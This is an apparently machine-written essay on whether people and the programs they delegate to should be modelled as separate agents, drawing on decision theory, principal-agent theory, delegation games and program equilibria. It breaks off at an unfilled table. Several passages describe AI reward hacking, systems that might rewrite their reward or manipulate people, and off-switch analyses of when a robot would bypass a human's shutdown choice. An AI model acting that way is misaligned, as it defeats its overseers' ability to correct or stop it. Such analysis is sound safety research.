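# Whether humans and algorithms can be modelled as separate agents with distinct preferences

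## Agents, preferences and the line between person and program

Researchers in game theory, the philosophy of action and artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether a person and the algorithm they use are one agent or two. The question arises whenever people delegate a choice to another party or to a program. For example, an advertiser enters a few figures and software bids for advertising slots in a series of auctions, or a passenger states a destination and the car picks the route. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic ran a market among 69 of its employees in which programs built on its Claude models advertised people's belongings, haggled over them and closed the sales without human approval. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the programs struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to hand over the goods. An economist modelling that market has to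 decide who the parties were. The employees owned the goods and the money, but the programs chose the prices, so the economist could also treat the programs as parties with aims of their own.

In a simple example, a seller tells an AI agent to sell a used 2020 Toyota Camry. (An AI agent is a software product, usually built on a language model, that uses tools to carry out tasks over several steps.) The buyer also has an AI agent, and the two programs exchange offers. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could buy from a dealer for $22,000. Any price in between leaves both people better off, so they have $4,000 to divide, and they lose all of it if the talks fail. Imas, Lee and Misra gave these figures to people who wrote instructions for bargaining programs (*Agentic Interactions*, 2026).

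### Preferences and the numbers that stand for them

The term "AI agent" is a product label, so it doesn't establish that a program is an agent in the sense used in decision theory. There, an agent is anything that theorists describe as choosing among options according to its preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines an economic agent as "an entity with preferences", which can include bears, bees, firms and countries as well as people. The encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* (2015) is stricter, requiring that an agent, usually an individual person, be capable of deliberation and action. A bargaining program whose choices follow a steady pattern easily meets the broader definition, but it takes an argument to show that it meets the stricter one. Part of the dispute therefore depends on which definition is used.

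Other researchers treat agency as a matter of degree. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) describe a system as more agentic when its operators specify less about how to reach the goal, when it affects the world more directly without a human in between, when it acts more as if someone had trained it towards an objective, and when it plans further ahead. By that measure, a program that bargains over the Camry has more agency than a website that lists it.

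Preferences are a ranking of outcomes that guides choice. Theorists usually require the ranking to be complete, meaning that it compares any two outcomes, and transitive, meaning that anyone who ranks B above A and C above B also ranks C above A. A trader can exploit someone whose ranking runs in a circle by leading them from A to B to C and back to A, charging a little for the last step, and starting again. A utility function can represent any complete and transitive ranking of a finite set of outcomes by assigning higher numbers to more preferred outcomes. When only the order matters, 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000 represent a ranking of three outcomes just as well as 3, 2 and 1.

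A model of bargaining needs the strength of each preference as well as the order, because turning down an offer is a gamble. The standard method, due to Frank Ramsey and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses gambles to measure that strength. The seller has three possible outcomes: the trade-in at $18,000, a sale at $20,000 and a sale at $22,000. A cautious seller might find a certain $20,000 exactly as good as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of $22,000 and a 1/4 chance of the trade-in. If the worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, the middle one has a utility of 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

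The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Multiplying each utility by 4 and adding 1 gives 1, 4 and 5. The gamble is then worth 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 5 = 4, the same as the certain $20,000, so the new numbers describe the same seller. Squaring the original numbers gives 0, 9/16 and 1, which keeps the order of the outcomes but changes the attitude to risk. The gamble is still worth 3/4, but the certain $20,000 is now worth only 9/16, so these numbers describe someone more willing to take risks. In general, two utility functions u and v describe the same preferences exactly when multiplying one by a positive number and adding a constant gives the other, so that v = a·u + b with a > 0. This is called a positive affine transformation. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) uses this rule to compare people with their programs.

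This rule gives the phrase "distinct preferences" an exact meaning. Imagine a seller who cares only about expected money, and a program whose score rises by one point for every $40 above $18,000. At a price of $20,000 the seller counts a gain of 2,000 and the program a score of 50, but their preferences are identical. A second program, which scores one point for any sale and none for a failure, does have distinct preferences. It prefers a certain sale at $18,100 to an even chance of a sale at $21,000, although the gamble is worth $1,500 to the seller and the certain sale only $100. Because each scale has its own zero and its own unit, a utility of 50 for the program and 4 for the seller does not mean that the program has the stronger preference. Without further assumptions, nothing about the two scales can show which preference is stronger.

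### Two readings of "it prefers a quick sale"

Nothing said so far depends on what, if anything, goes on inside the agent. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) illustrates two views of this with a man who leaves the office to buy a cappuccino. The ordinary explanation is that he wanted coffee and believed the café had some. On the mentalist view, his want is a real state that helps cause the walk, as real as the electrons that physicists also cannot see directly. On the behaviourist view, "he prefers coffee" is a compact description of what he does, which helps organise the observations but does not refer to anything inside him.

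In economics, the behaviourist reading goes back at least to 1938, when Paul Samuelson redefined utility as whatever an agent's behaviour shows it to be consistently making more probable. This makes "agents maximise their utility" true by definition, so no observation could refute it. Many theorists still like the result because it lets one theory cover both bees and firms. Dietrich and List object that the behaviourist reading confuses the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists use pots as evidence for theories about how people lived, and choices may likewise be the best evidence of preferences without being all that preferences are. Most philosophers and decision theorists agree with them at least that a preference is a judgement that explains choice.

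This old disagreement about what a preference is matters more for programs. If a preference is only a pattern in behaviour, then a program that reliably closes deals early prefers a quick sale, and there is nothing further to find out. This reading makes it hard to deny preferences to anything, since, as Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, one can describe every system with outputs as if it pursued a goal. If a preference is an inner state that causes choices, then attributing one to the program also implies that the same state will affect its choices elsewhere, for instance when it sells a bicycle under different instructions. That stronger claim could be false even if the program's record so far fits it perfectly.

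A single choice reveals little about whether a program has preferences of its own, as an episode from Anthropic's market shows. One employee told the program that it could buy one thing under $5 as a gift to itself. It offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, explaining that they were exactly the kind of weird thing it would want, and Anthropic now keeps the balls in the office on its behalf. The purchase gives a mentalist no reason to think the liking existed before the program announced it, and a behaviourist would need repeated choices before there was a pattern to describe. A program carrying out the employee's wish for an amusing gift would also have done the same thing.

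### The car sale with two players and with four

In game theory, a game is a situation in which at least one agent can do as well as possible only by anticipating how others will respond. The agents are called players. Each player has a set of strategies, which are complete plans for responding to whatever the others might do, and payoffs, which are the player's utilities for the outcomes that the combined strategies produce. Listing the players, their strategies and their payoffs specifies the game.

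Each side of the car sale can either hold out for a better price or give way, and the table shows the assumed prices. The two people's payoffs are the dollars the seller gains compared with trading the car in and the buyer saves compared with buying from a dealer.

| What the two sides do | Price | Seller | Buyer | Seller's program | Buyer's program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold out | no sale | 0 | 0 | ? | ? |
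| Only the seller's side holds out | $21,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | ? | ? |
| Only the buyer's side holds out | $19,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | ? | ? |
| Both give way | $20,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | ? | ? |

In the two-player version, the players are the people. Each chooses an instruction, the program carries it out, and the last two columns drop out. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) models automated bidding and trading this way. The users are the players in a "meta-game", their moves are the settings they give their programs, and their true utilities determine who has done well. The programs also maximise something, but what that is depends on what the user enters, so it counts as part of the user's move.

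The usual prediction for such a game is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Both sides giving way is not one. If the buyer's side is going to give way, the seller does better by holding out, for 3,000 instead of 2,000. With fixed instructions the only equilibria are the two lopsided ones, in which one side holds out and the other gives way. (There is a third in which each person tosses a coin, and it sometimes ends with no sale.)

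The four-player version gives no prediction until the question marks are replaced with payoffs for the programs. Suppose that each program gets 1 for any sale and 0 for none, and that the programs, not the people, decide when to give way. A program that gives way then gets 1 whatever the other does, while one that holds out risks getting 0. Giving way is never worse and sometimes better, so the natural prediction is that both programs give way and the car sells for $20,000. No pair of fixed instructions could sustain that outcome as an equilibrium between the people. If each program's payoff is instead its owner's dollar payoff divided by 40, the programs' payoffs are positive affine transformations of their owners', and the lopsided equilibria return. Adding the programs as players changes the prediction here only if their preferences differ from those of the people they act for.

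The modeller also has to specify who can make which moves and who knows what. In the delegation games of Sourbut and colleagues, the people have payoffs but only the programs act. The payoffs are the hardest part to specify because it is unclear where to get them. In the experiment by Imas and colleagues, a cash bonus that grew with the surplus gave the human participants their goal, but nothing comparable set a goal for the programs.

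One could take the program's payoffs from the user's instructions, but Imas and colleagues stress that these form an incomplete contract between user and program, since nobody can write down what to do in every contingency. One could instead use the reward that developers gave the model in training, but *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that a trained system may not take that reward as its own goal. The remaining option is to infer preferences from behaviour, which can mislead. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and whose program agreed to pay $900. A program that valued any purchase above none would do that, but so would one that shared the buyer's preferences exactly and made a mistake. Telling them apart takes many negotiations. The program that prefers any purchase should overpay when that secures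 the purchase, while the error-prone one should also sometimes walk away from bargains.

### Boundary, preferences and purpose

Arguments over "one agent or two" often run together three different matters.

One question is where an agent's boundary lies. Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Software allows more ways to draw the boundary. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everybody in two of the four parallel versions of Anthropic's market. If the Camry's seller and buyer both use that model, the sale has four parties when each running copy is counted separately, but three when the model is counted once. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a home assistant that spawns seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection,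 and ask whether the result is one agent or eighteen.

A person and a program can be separate things without each having preferences of its own. A pocket calculator is separate from its owner but has no preferences, and two business partners are separate people even if they want exactly the same outcome. People can therefore agree that the seller's program is a distinct thing and still disagree about whether it has any preferences to record in its columns of the table.

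The choice of description also depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to predict prices can try both versions of the game and keep the one that forecasts better. A designer, however, partly chooses the boundary between agents and their payoffs. *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* starts from the observation that research normally takes each agent's identity and preferences as given, but whoever builds an AI system has to specify where one agent in it ends and another begins, and what each is to maximise.

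For assigning blame, Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each action of an AI system to a human who may have to answer for it, from "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals of their own. A court deciding only whether the seller or the software company should compensate a cheated buyer needs thin identity. A law meant to deter the programs themselves needs thick identity, because a penalty on the wrong unit deters nothing. Treating a program as an agent does not excuse the humans involved. Chan and colleagues compare this to negligent hiring, where an employer can be liable for harm an employee does, even though the employee is also an agent.

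### Five positions

Because these matters are separate, some of the positions people defend are compatible, and a person may hold one when making predictions and another when assigning blame.

1. The person and the program are separate players with separate preferences, and their interests can conflict as an employer's and an employee's can.
2. The program is the person's instrument, or the strategy that the person has chosen, and the person is the only player on that side.
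3. The person and the program are partners in a joint action, which is something that two or more parties do together and not merely side by side.
4. The agent is the combined system of person and machine, whose behaviour neither part produces alone.
5. Whether something is an agent at all, and where it ends, depends on a reference frame, meaning the set of prior choices, such as where to put the boundary, that any such judgement requires.

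## Person and program as two players with separate preferences

Economists had a theory of delegation between parties with different aims long before anyone delegated to software. In principal-agent theory, a principal hands a task to an agent, as an owner does to a manager. "Agent" here means whoever acts for the principal, which is narrower than its meaning in decision theory. Michael Jensen and William Meckling made one of the theory's most influential contributions in 1976. Korinek and Balwit (2022) write in *Aligned with Whom?* that work in this tradition assumes the two parties start with different goals and the principal has trouble observing whether the agent has served the principal's goals. A manager who dislikes hard work can blame a bad year on the market, and the owner may be unable to check. The theorist looks for a contract under which the manager gains by doing what the owner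 wants.

People delegate because the agent knows more or has more time, and the agent needs some discretion to use that advantage. The owner therefore can't solve the problem by dictating every move, but the same discretion lets the agent pursue its own goals. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies this literature to AI systems that support decisions, cites the economist Wouter Dessein's result that delegation is efficient only when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

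### A reward function as an incomplete contract

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the theory to machines by comparing a contract with a reward function, the rule by which developers score a system's behaviour in training. A complete contract would state the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance and would align the two parties perfectly. Real contracts, like a user's instructions to a bargaining program, are incomplete, partly because drafting takes effort and some of what matters is too hard to measure or to prove to a court. Developers face similar limits when they write reward functions. OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to score highly by circling the targets without finishing the race.

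Some of the economists' remedies also apply to algorithms. Teachers paid by test scores may drill for the test and neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better than a reward for what is easy to measure. Similarly, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the developers of a self-driving car may have to weaken its reward for speed for a much less reliable reward for courtesy to other drivers to have any effect.

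Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge an obvious objection, that people come to a job with their own utility functions, whereas a developer gives a program its goal. They agree that developer and program share a goal in principle, but reply that the program pursues the goal as the developer stated it, which may not be the goal the developer had in mind. Once training has begun, any gap between the two creates a conflict of interest. They call a system "weakly strategic" if it does well by its stated reward at the expense of what people value, and "strongly strategic" if it might also rewrite that reward or manipulate people. The boat is strategic only in a loose sense, since it was not responding to anything its developers did. But the argument explains how a program could have distinct preferences even though it had none before somebody built it.

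Korinek and Balwit think the contrast between people and programs is smaller than it looks. Parents instil goals in their children and managers try to inspire their staff, so a principal can sometimes change a human agent's goals too, instead of paying the agent to set them aside. Korinek and Balwit also distinguish three ways delegation can go wrong: the principal may misjudge her own goals, she may convey them badly, or the agent may turn them into the wrong actions. In the first two cases the program ends up with a goal that differs from what she really wants, while in the third it has the right goal but pursues it incompetently.

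The analogy with employees breaks down over terms that a contract leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a mover whose contract pays her by the box and doesn't mention a vase that later appears in her path. She walks around it because breaking it would bring legal liability, punishment by her employer or guilt. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes ignores the vase. The mover's private interests, which cause the trouble in principal-agent theory, also let other people hold her to unwritten terms. Unless a program has comparable interests, wages and dismissal can't influence it, and developers have to change its goal instead.

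### Two sets of payoffs for the same moves

Principal-agent theory usually deals with one principal and one agent. Sourbut and colleagues extend it to several people whose programs interact. Their delegation game, D = (S, u, û), has three parts: the combinations of moves the programs can make (S), the programs' utilities for each combination (u), and the people's utilities for the same combinations (û).

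In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. A car scores 6 for the autobahn and 2 for the beachfront. If both choose the same road, they slow each other down, and each loses 3 points on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. The passengers have their own preferences.

| Route of first car / second car | First car | Second car | First passenger | Second passenger |
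|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn / autobahn | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Autobahn / beachfront | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Beachfront / autobahn | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Beachfront / beachfront | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Each car has a higher payoff on the autobahn whatever the other does: 3 instead of 2 if the other car is also there, and 6 instead of 0 if it is not. The only equilibrium therefore has both cars on the autobahn, where the passengers get 2 and 3, a total of 5. The passengers would do best with the first car on the beachfront and the second on the autobahn, which would give them 4 and 6, a total of 10, or twice what they get in equilibrium.

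Suppose the first car had its passenger's payoffs and everything else stayed the same. The second car would still take the autobahn, and the first would do better on the beachfront, getting 4 instead of 2. The cars would reach the best outcome without further coordination. A model with only the passengers as players also leads to that outcome, because the beachfront is never worse for the first passenger and the autobahn is never worse for the second. If the cars' own payoffs were left out, the model would therefore not show any of the loss.

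### Measuring alignment and capability

Sourbut and colleagues call the first car's behaviour a failure of control, meaning that a program does not act as its own user would want. In a failure of cooperation, the programs interfere with each other. Either failure can come from the programs' preferences or from their competence, so there are four things to measure.

To compare a car's preferences with its passenger's, they first remove the arbitrary zero and unit from each utility function:

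u_ν = (u − c) / m(u − c)

Here c is a central value of the utilities, and m measures the overall size of what remains after subtracting it. Two utility functions become identical under this formula exactly when they represent the same preferences. Individual alignment is then

1 − ½ · m(û_ν − u_ν)

which is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones. In the worked example, c is the midpoint between the highest and lowest utility, which is 3 for everyone, and m is the largest remaining number, ignoring signs. For the first car and its passenger, the calculation gives these figures.

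| Route of first car / second car | First car, normalised | First passenger, normalised | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn / autobahn | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Autobahn / beachfront | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Beachfront / autobahn | −1/3 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Beachfront / beachfront | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The largest gap is 4/3, so their alignment is 1 − ½ × 4/3 = 1/3. For the second car and its passenger the largest gap is only 1/3, and their alignment is 5/6. (Using the largest gap keeps the arithmetic simple, but it can give a score of 0 to preferences that are not exact opposites. The general definition avoids this by requiring a measure such as ordinary Euclidean distance.)

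A low score doesn't mean that people will lose by delegating, because the harm from a difference in preferences depends on the rest of the game. In the Camry sale, a program that counts any sale as 1 and a failure as 0 also has an alignment of 1/3 with the seller, by the same arithmetic. Yet two such programs always close the deal and divide the $4,000 evenly.

Individual capability measures how well a program does by its own payoffs, given what the others do. It is the program's gain over its worst available payoff, divided by the difference between its best and worst available payoffs. If the second car is on the autobahn, the first gets 3 by taking the autobahn and 2 by taking the beachfront. Its capability is therefore 1 if it takes the autobahn, 0 if it takes the beachfront, and 1/2 if it chooses at random.

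The two collective measures apply to the programs as a group. One compares their preferences with each other, and the other measures how far they get from their worst equilibrium towards their highest possible total. The cars' equilibrium total is 6, and they could reach 8 by taking different roads. Taking different roads would help the passengers less reliably than better control of the first car, because the cars' total is 8 whichever of them takes the beachfront, but the passengers' total is 10 if the first car does and only 6 if the second does.

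### When every program does what its user wants

Sourbut and colleagues prove that people can lose almost everything at stake even if every program shares its user's preferences exactly and always makes its best reply. The proof uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. For example, suppose two people get 0.95 each if their programs cooperate and 0.05 each if both defect, while if only one defects, its user gets 1 and the other person gets 0. Two faithful and competent programs both defect, so each person gets 0.05 instead of 0.95. Moving 0.05 closer to 0 and 0.95 closer to 1 brings the loss as near to total as desired.

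As in the Camry sale, counting the programs as players doesn't change the prediction if their payoffs merely copy their users'. An ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma between the two users gives the same result. The lemma is a good reason to do more than make each program obedient, but it is no reason to count the programs as extra players. The first car is better evidence for doing so, because its behaviour makes sense only if it has payoffs that its passenger doesn't share.

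Cooperating programs can also fail to achieve the highest total utility for their users, even when each is perfectly aligned with its own user. Suppose that two programs can secure either a gain of 2 for the first program's user or a gain of 3 for the second's, and that the first program multiplies its user's utilities by 10. Both programs are still perfectly aligned, since only the scale differs. But if they maximise the sum of their own scores, they will choose 20 over 3, and the users will get a total of 2 instead of 3. Perfect alignment and perfect cooperation guarantee only that no user could gain without another losing. To reach the highest total, the programs must also give the users the right relative weights. This assumes that one can compare utilities between people, which the utilities alone do not establish.

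By the main theorem, the people's average utility falls short of the best available by at most the sum of a term for misalignment between people and programs, a term for the programs' failure to maximise their own total, and a term for wrong weights. Sourbut and colleagues also simulated random games with about ten outcomes each, varying one of the four measures while holding the other three at 0.9. The people's average welfare rose with each measure. They judged alignment more important than capability in these games, because programs can coordinate fairly easily when there are so few outcomes.

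This analysis takes the programs' payoffs as given. The researchers found alignment much easier to estimate than capability from limited observations, but they assumed a record of the payoffs to both people and programs, which a user of a bargaining program does not have. The researchers concede that utility and welfare in the ordinary sense may be "absent entirely" in an artificial system, and rely instead on the preferences embodied in its behaviour. Their framework therefore shows what follows if a program has separate preferences, but not how often programs do.

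### Two players with one reward function

Separate players can share the same preferences. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) contrasts its approach with Jensen and Meckling's. It argues that agents in economics are people with their own desires, whereas misalignment in AI comes entirely from missing information, because developers would program in the correct reward function if they could write it down. Its model, a type of assistance game, has a human and a robot who both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is. The robot has to learn the reward while acting, and it does not take on the human's tastes. For example, a robot that notices its owner wants coffee should make the coffee without wanting any itself.

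An example with office supplies shows why the model still needs two players. The human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, the human slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1.

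If she makes two staples, however, the robot infers that she strongly prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that in the best equilibrium she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. She is teaching and the robot is learning, although neither has a reward for doing so. Modelling the robot as a passive tool would leave out her reason for choosing the less valuable pair.

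The same researchers also prove a result that supports treating the pair as one agent. For every pair of strategies in such a game, a single decision-maker could achieve the same total reward by telling the human what to do for each possible θ and the robot what to do given what both have observed. Finding the best plan therefore does not require two agents. But the result assumes that both parties follow a plan fixed in advance, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody can program the human to do that. In practice the two remain separate because they know different things and choose separately, even though they want the same thing.

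### A robot that may override the person it serves

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a robot that shares a human's payoffs would let the human switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, but it is unsure what U is. It can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or press the off switch.

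Suppose the robot thinks U is 4 with probability 3/4 and −4 with probability 1/4. Acting at once is worth 3/4 × 4 − 1/4 × 4 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, a human who knows U and chooses rationally will permit the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 3/4 × 4 = 3. The robot therefore does best by leaving the switch alone. With a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might turn out either good or bad, because the human's decision supplies information the robot lacks.

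That advantage shrinks if the human makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever U is, waiting is worth 3 − 4e, which falls below 2 once e exceeds 1/4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. A robot that is certain the action is good has nothing to learn from waiting, so any chance that the human will wrongly stop it is a reason to bypass her. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

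*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the analysis to cases where the human and the robot each know something the other does not. If the human knows everything the robot knows, the robot has reason always to defer. In some other cases, giving the human more information makes the robot defer less. A robot can therefore override a human whose preferences it shares exactly, so defiance alone is not evidence that their preferences differ.

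### One program per person, and other simplifications

In a delegation game, each person has one program, and only the programs act. Sourbut and colleagues made both assumptions for simplicity, but real arrangements often violate them. When one model represents both sides of a sale, as Claude did in Anthropic's market, it is unclear whether the two running copies should have separate payoffs. One side can also have several principals, since Korinek and Balwit observe that different parties may create, operate and control the same system.

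Sometimes it is more useful to model the person and the program as a single player. *Delegation Rights* (2026) models a user and an AI agent that operates the user's account on another company's platform as a coalition that bargains with the platform. If the platform has control, it can block the software when talks fail. If the user has a protected right to delegate, the coalition can carry on through the software, by hand or through a technical workaround, which strengthens its bargaining position. Separate payoffs for user and agent would add little to that comparison, but they would matter if the agent could make a deal with the platform at the user's expense, which the coalition model cannot represent.

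Full delegation is also rarer than the model implies, since people often make the final decision. *Behavioural feasible set* draws on Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and the initiative. A manager who approves an option from a menu that an AI system drew up still has formal authority, but the system may hold much of the real authority. The off-switch game is closer to this situation because the human also has a move.

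Finally, both sets of payoffs stay fixed during the game. Korinek and Balwit note that people weigh competing values differently over time, and that their behaviour may not fit any utility function. A program's advice could cause such a shift, and its own goals may vary from task to task. An alignment score calculated at the start of the game could be wrong by the end.

### Conflict between a person and their program

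Even with these limits, the two-player view can describe a program that works against the person it acts for, which is harder to describe under the rival views. If the program is only an instrument, a bad result has to come from a poor instruction or a fault. Partners in a joint action are supposed to share an aim, and a single combined agent has no second party to conflict with. Chan and colleagues apply the word "agency" to algorithms partly to counter the belief that developers fully control what their systems do. They argue that people who rule out such agency in principle will not recognise when they are giving up their own.

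Still, a program may disappoint its user even when their preferences don't conflict. It may have made a mistake, have information the user lacks, or be unable to do what the user wants. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) studies people who each decide what to report to a program that then acts for them. It proves that their game is the original game without the strategies that call for actions they cannot get the program to take. A person could lose a great deal from having fewer strategies, without any conflict of interest.

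The measures of alignment and capability suggest that we can tell distinct preferences from incompetence by improving the program's choices and seeing whether its user gains. An upgrade would help the first car's passenger if the car shared her preferences but often blundered, but it will hurt her if the car has the payoffs in the table. When the second car is on the autobahn, the passenger gets 3 on average if the first car chooses at random, but 2 if it always makes its own best choice.

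A defender of the instrument view can reply that a badly aimed tool also does more damage when it is more powerful. This reply works well for a tool that repeats one mistake, but less well for a program that finds another route to the same result after its user blocks the first, because the user has to know what the program is pursuing to predict the new route. A defender might still call the program a tool with the wrong goal, but on the behaviourist reading of preferences, that is the same as calling it a player whose preferences differ from its user's.

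## The program as its user's instrument or strategy

A user can have good reason to give a program a goal that differs from their own. Suppose the Camry's seller and buyer use simple programs that split the difference between the lowest price the seller claims they would accept and the highest the buyer claims they would pay. If both enter their true limits, $18,000 and $22,000, the car sells for $20,000. If the seller enters $20,000 instead, it sells for $21,000. The seller's program now treats a sale at $19,000 as a loss, although the seller would gain from it. In the behaviourist sense, the program's preferences differ from the seller's, but the seller created the difference on purpose and earns an extra $1,000 from it. On the instrument view, the program is therefore a move by the seller, the only party on that side with anything to gain or lose.

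### Owners who want managers unlike themselves

Economists first worked out this idea for human employees. *Delegation and the theory of the firm* (2009), a reprint of a 1985 article by John Vickers, opens with Thomas Schelling's observation that extortionists use thugs or sadists because such people make a threat believable. Vickers applies the point to a monopolist facing a possible competitor, which will make money by entering the market only if the monopolist doesn't fight back. Once the competitor has entered, fighting costs the monopolist more than sharing the market, so a threat to fight isn't believable. But if the monopolist's owner has put a manager who likes fighting in charge, the competitor stays away, and the owner earns more than under a manager devoted to profit.

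Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, turned this into a game with two stages. The owners of two competing firms first write their managers' contracts, and the managers then decide how much to produce. Each contract rewards the manager for

α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue.

Revenue is counted before costs, so a manager with this contract acts as if each unit cost only α times its real cost. With α = 0.8, a manager whose product costs $50 a unit treats it as costing $40 and produces more. The extra output lowers the market price, and the rival manager, who knows about the contract, responds by producing less. Each owner therefore wants a manager who values revenue as well as profit, although both owners care only about profit. When firms compete by setting prices instead of quantities, owners reward managers for keeping sales low, because a high price encourages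 the rival to raise its price too.

In ordinary principal-agent theory, a gap between the goals of owner and manager harms the owner, who tries to reduce it. Here the owner creates the gap. The managers are people with their own tastes, but the model leaves those tastes out because each contract determines what its manager maximises. So if one person controls what another pursues, a theorist can treat the second as the first's strategy without denying that the second has a mind.

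### Choosing a machine to play

At about the same time, game theorists began to study players who choose machines. Rubinstein's *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1986) models two players who each choose a machine to play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. A machine has a limited number of internal states. Each state specifies a move and which state follows each possible move by the opponent. "Tit for tat", which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move, needs two states. The players care first about their average payoff, but each state carries a tiny upkeep fee, so they prefer the simpler of two machines that earn the same.

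That small preference rules out permanent cooperation. If both players choose a machine that cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever, the machines cooperate in every round and never enter the punishing state. Each player would therefore remove that state to avoid maintaining it, but the other player could then gain by defecting without being punished. Suppose cooperation gives each player 2 a round, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 3 while the victim loses 1. Under Rubinstein's result, the two players' combined average is then at most 2 a round, compared with 4 under lasting cooperation.

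Rubinstein and Abreu (1988) call this a "machine game" in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*. Its payoffs and upkeep fees belong to the players. If a machine had its own interest in keeping its parts, it might keep its punishing state, and the prediction would change. Rubinstein used the machines to represent rules of human behaviour that are costly to follow, not software products, and he admitted that describing people this way is somewhat artificial.

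In a program equilibrium, the machines can also read each other. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave it a general form. Each player submits a program, and a computer runs them all. Each program is also a text that the others can inspect, so a player can submit one that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

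Two faithful programs that made their best replies in a Prisoner's Dilemma left their users with 0.05 each, when cooperation would have given them 0.95. Tennenholtz's program instead cooperates if the other program's text matches its own and defects otherwise. If both users submit it, each gets 0.95. A user who switches to any other program gets at most 0.05, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz proves that suitable programs can sustain any outcome the players could produce in the original game, as long as it gives each player at least as much as they could secure if all the others tried to minimize their payoff.

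Such agreements break easily, since one extra space in one of the texts would make both programs defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. They study programs that run the opponent's program to see what it does, so that two programs that act alike are treated the same.

Complicated strategic behaviour does not by itself make a program a player. Programs may inspect each other, cooperate on conditions and punish cheating, but none of them has a payoff in the model. It is harder to identify the player when a language model writes the program. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models submit programs, see the payoffs and rewrite their code for the next round. The submitted program is still a strategy, but the language model takes the player's place, which raises the question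 of whether the language model is itself a strategy of the person it works for.

### The game between users

Kolumbus and Nisan apply these ideas to learning software. In their meta-game, each user knows a private fact s, such as a firm's production cost, and enters a report p of it into their program. The report need not be true. The programs then play the same game against each other many times. In each round, a program tries to maximise u(p, a), where a stands for the actions of all the programs. Its user's payoff is the average over all rounds of u(s, a), the same function with the true fact in place of the report.

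The programs learn by minimising regret, which is the difference between what a program has earned and what it would have earned by always taking the best single action. Average regret shrinks towards zero over time. Kolumbus and Nisan stress that such programs have no "theory of mind" and never try to reward, punish or influence one another. Only the users think about how the other side will respond.

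Their main example is a competition between two firms that sell the same product, a type of game named after the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. If the firms produce quantities q₁ and q₂, the market price is 1 − (q₁ + q₂). Each unit really costs either firm 1/2, so the first firm's profit is q₁ × (price − 1/2). When the firms report costs of x₁ and x₂, the programs' average play approaches the only Nash equilibrium of the game with those reported costs, in which

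q₁ = (1 − 2x₁ + x₂) / 3,

and likewise for the second firm. The profits below use the true costs.

| Reported costs | First firm's output | Second firm's output | Price | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
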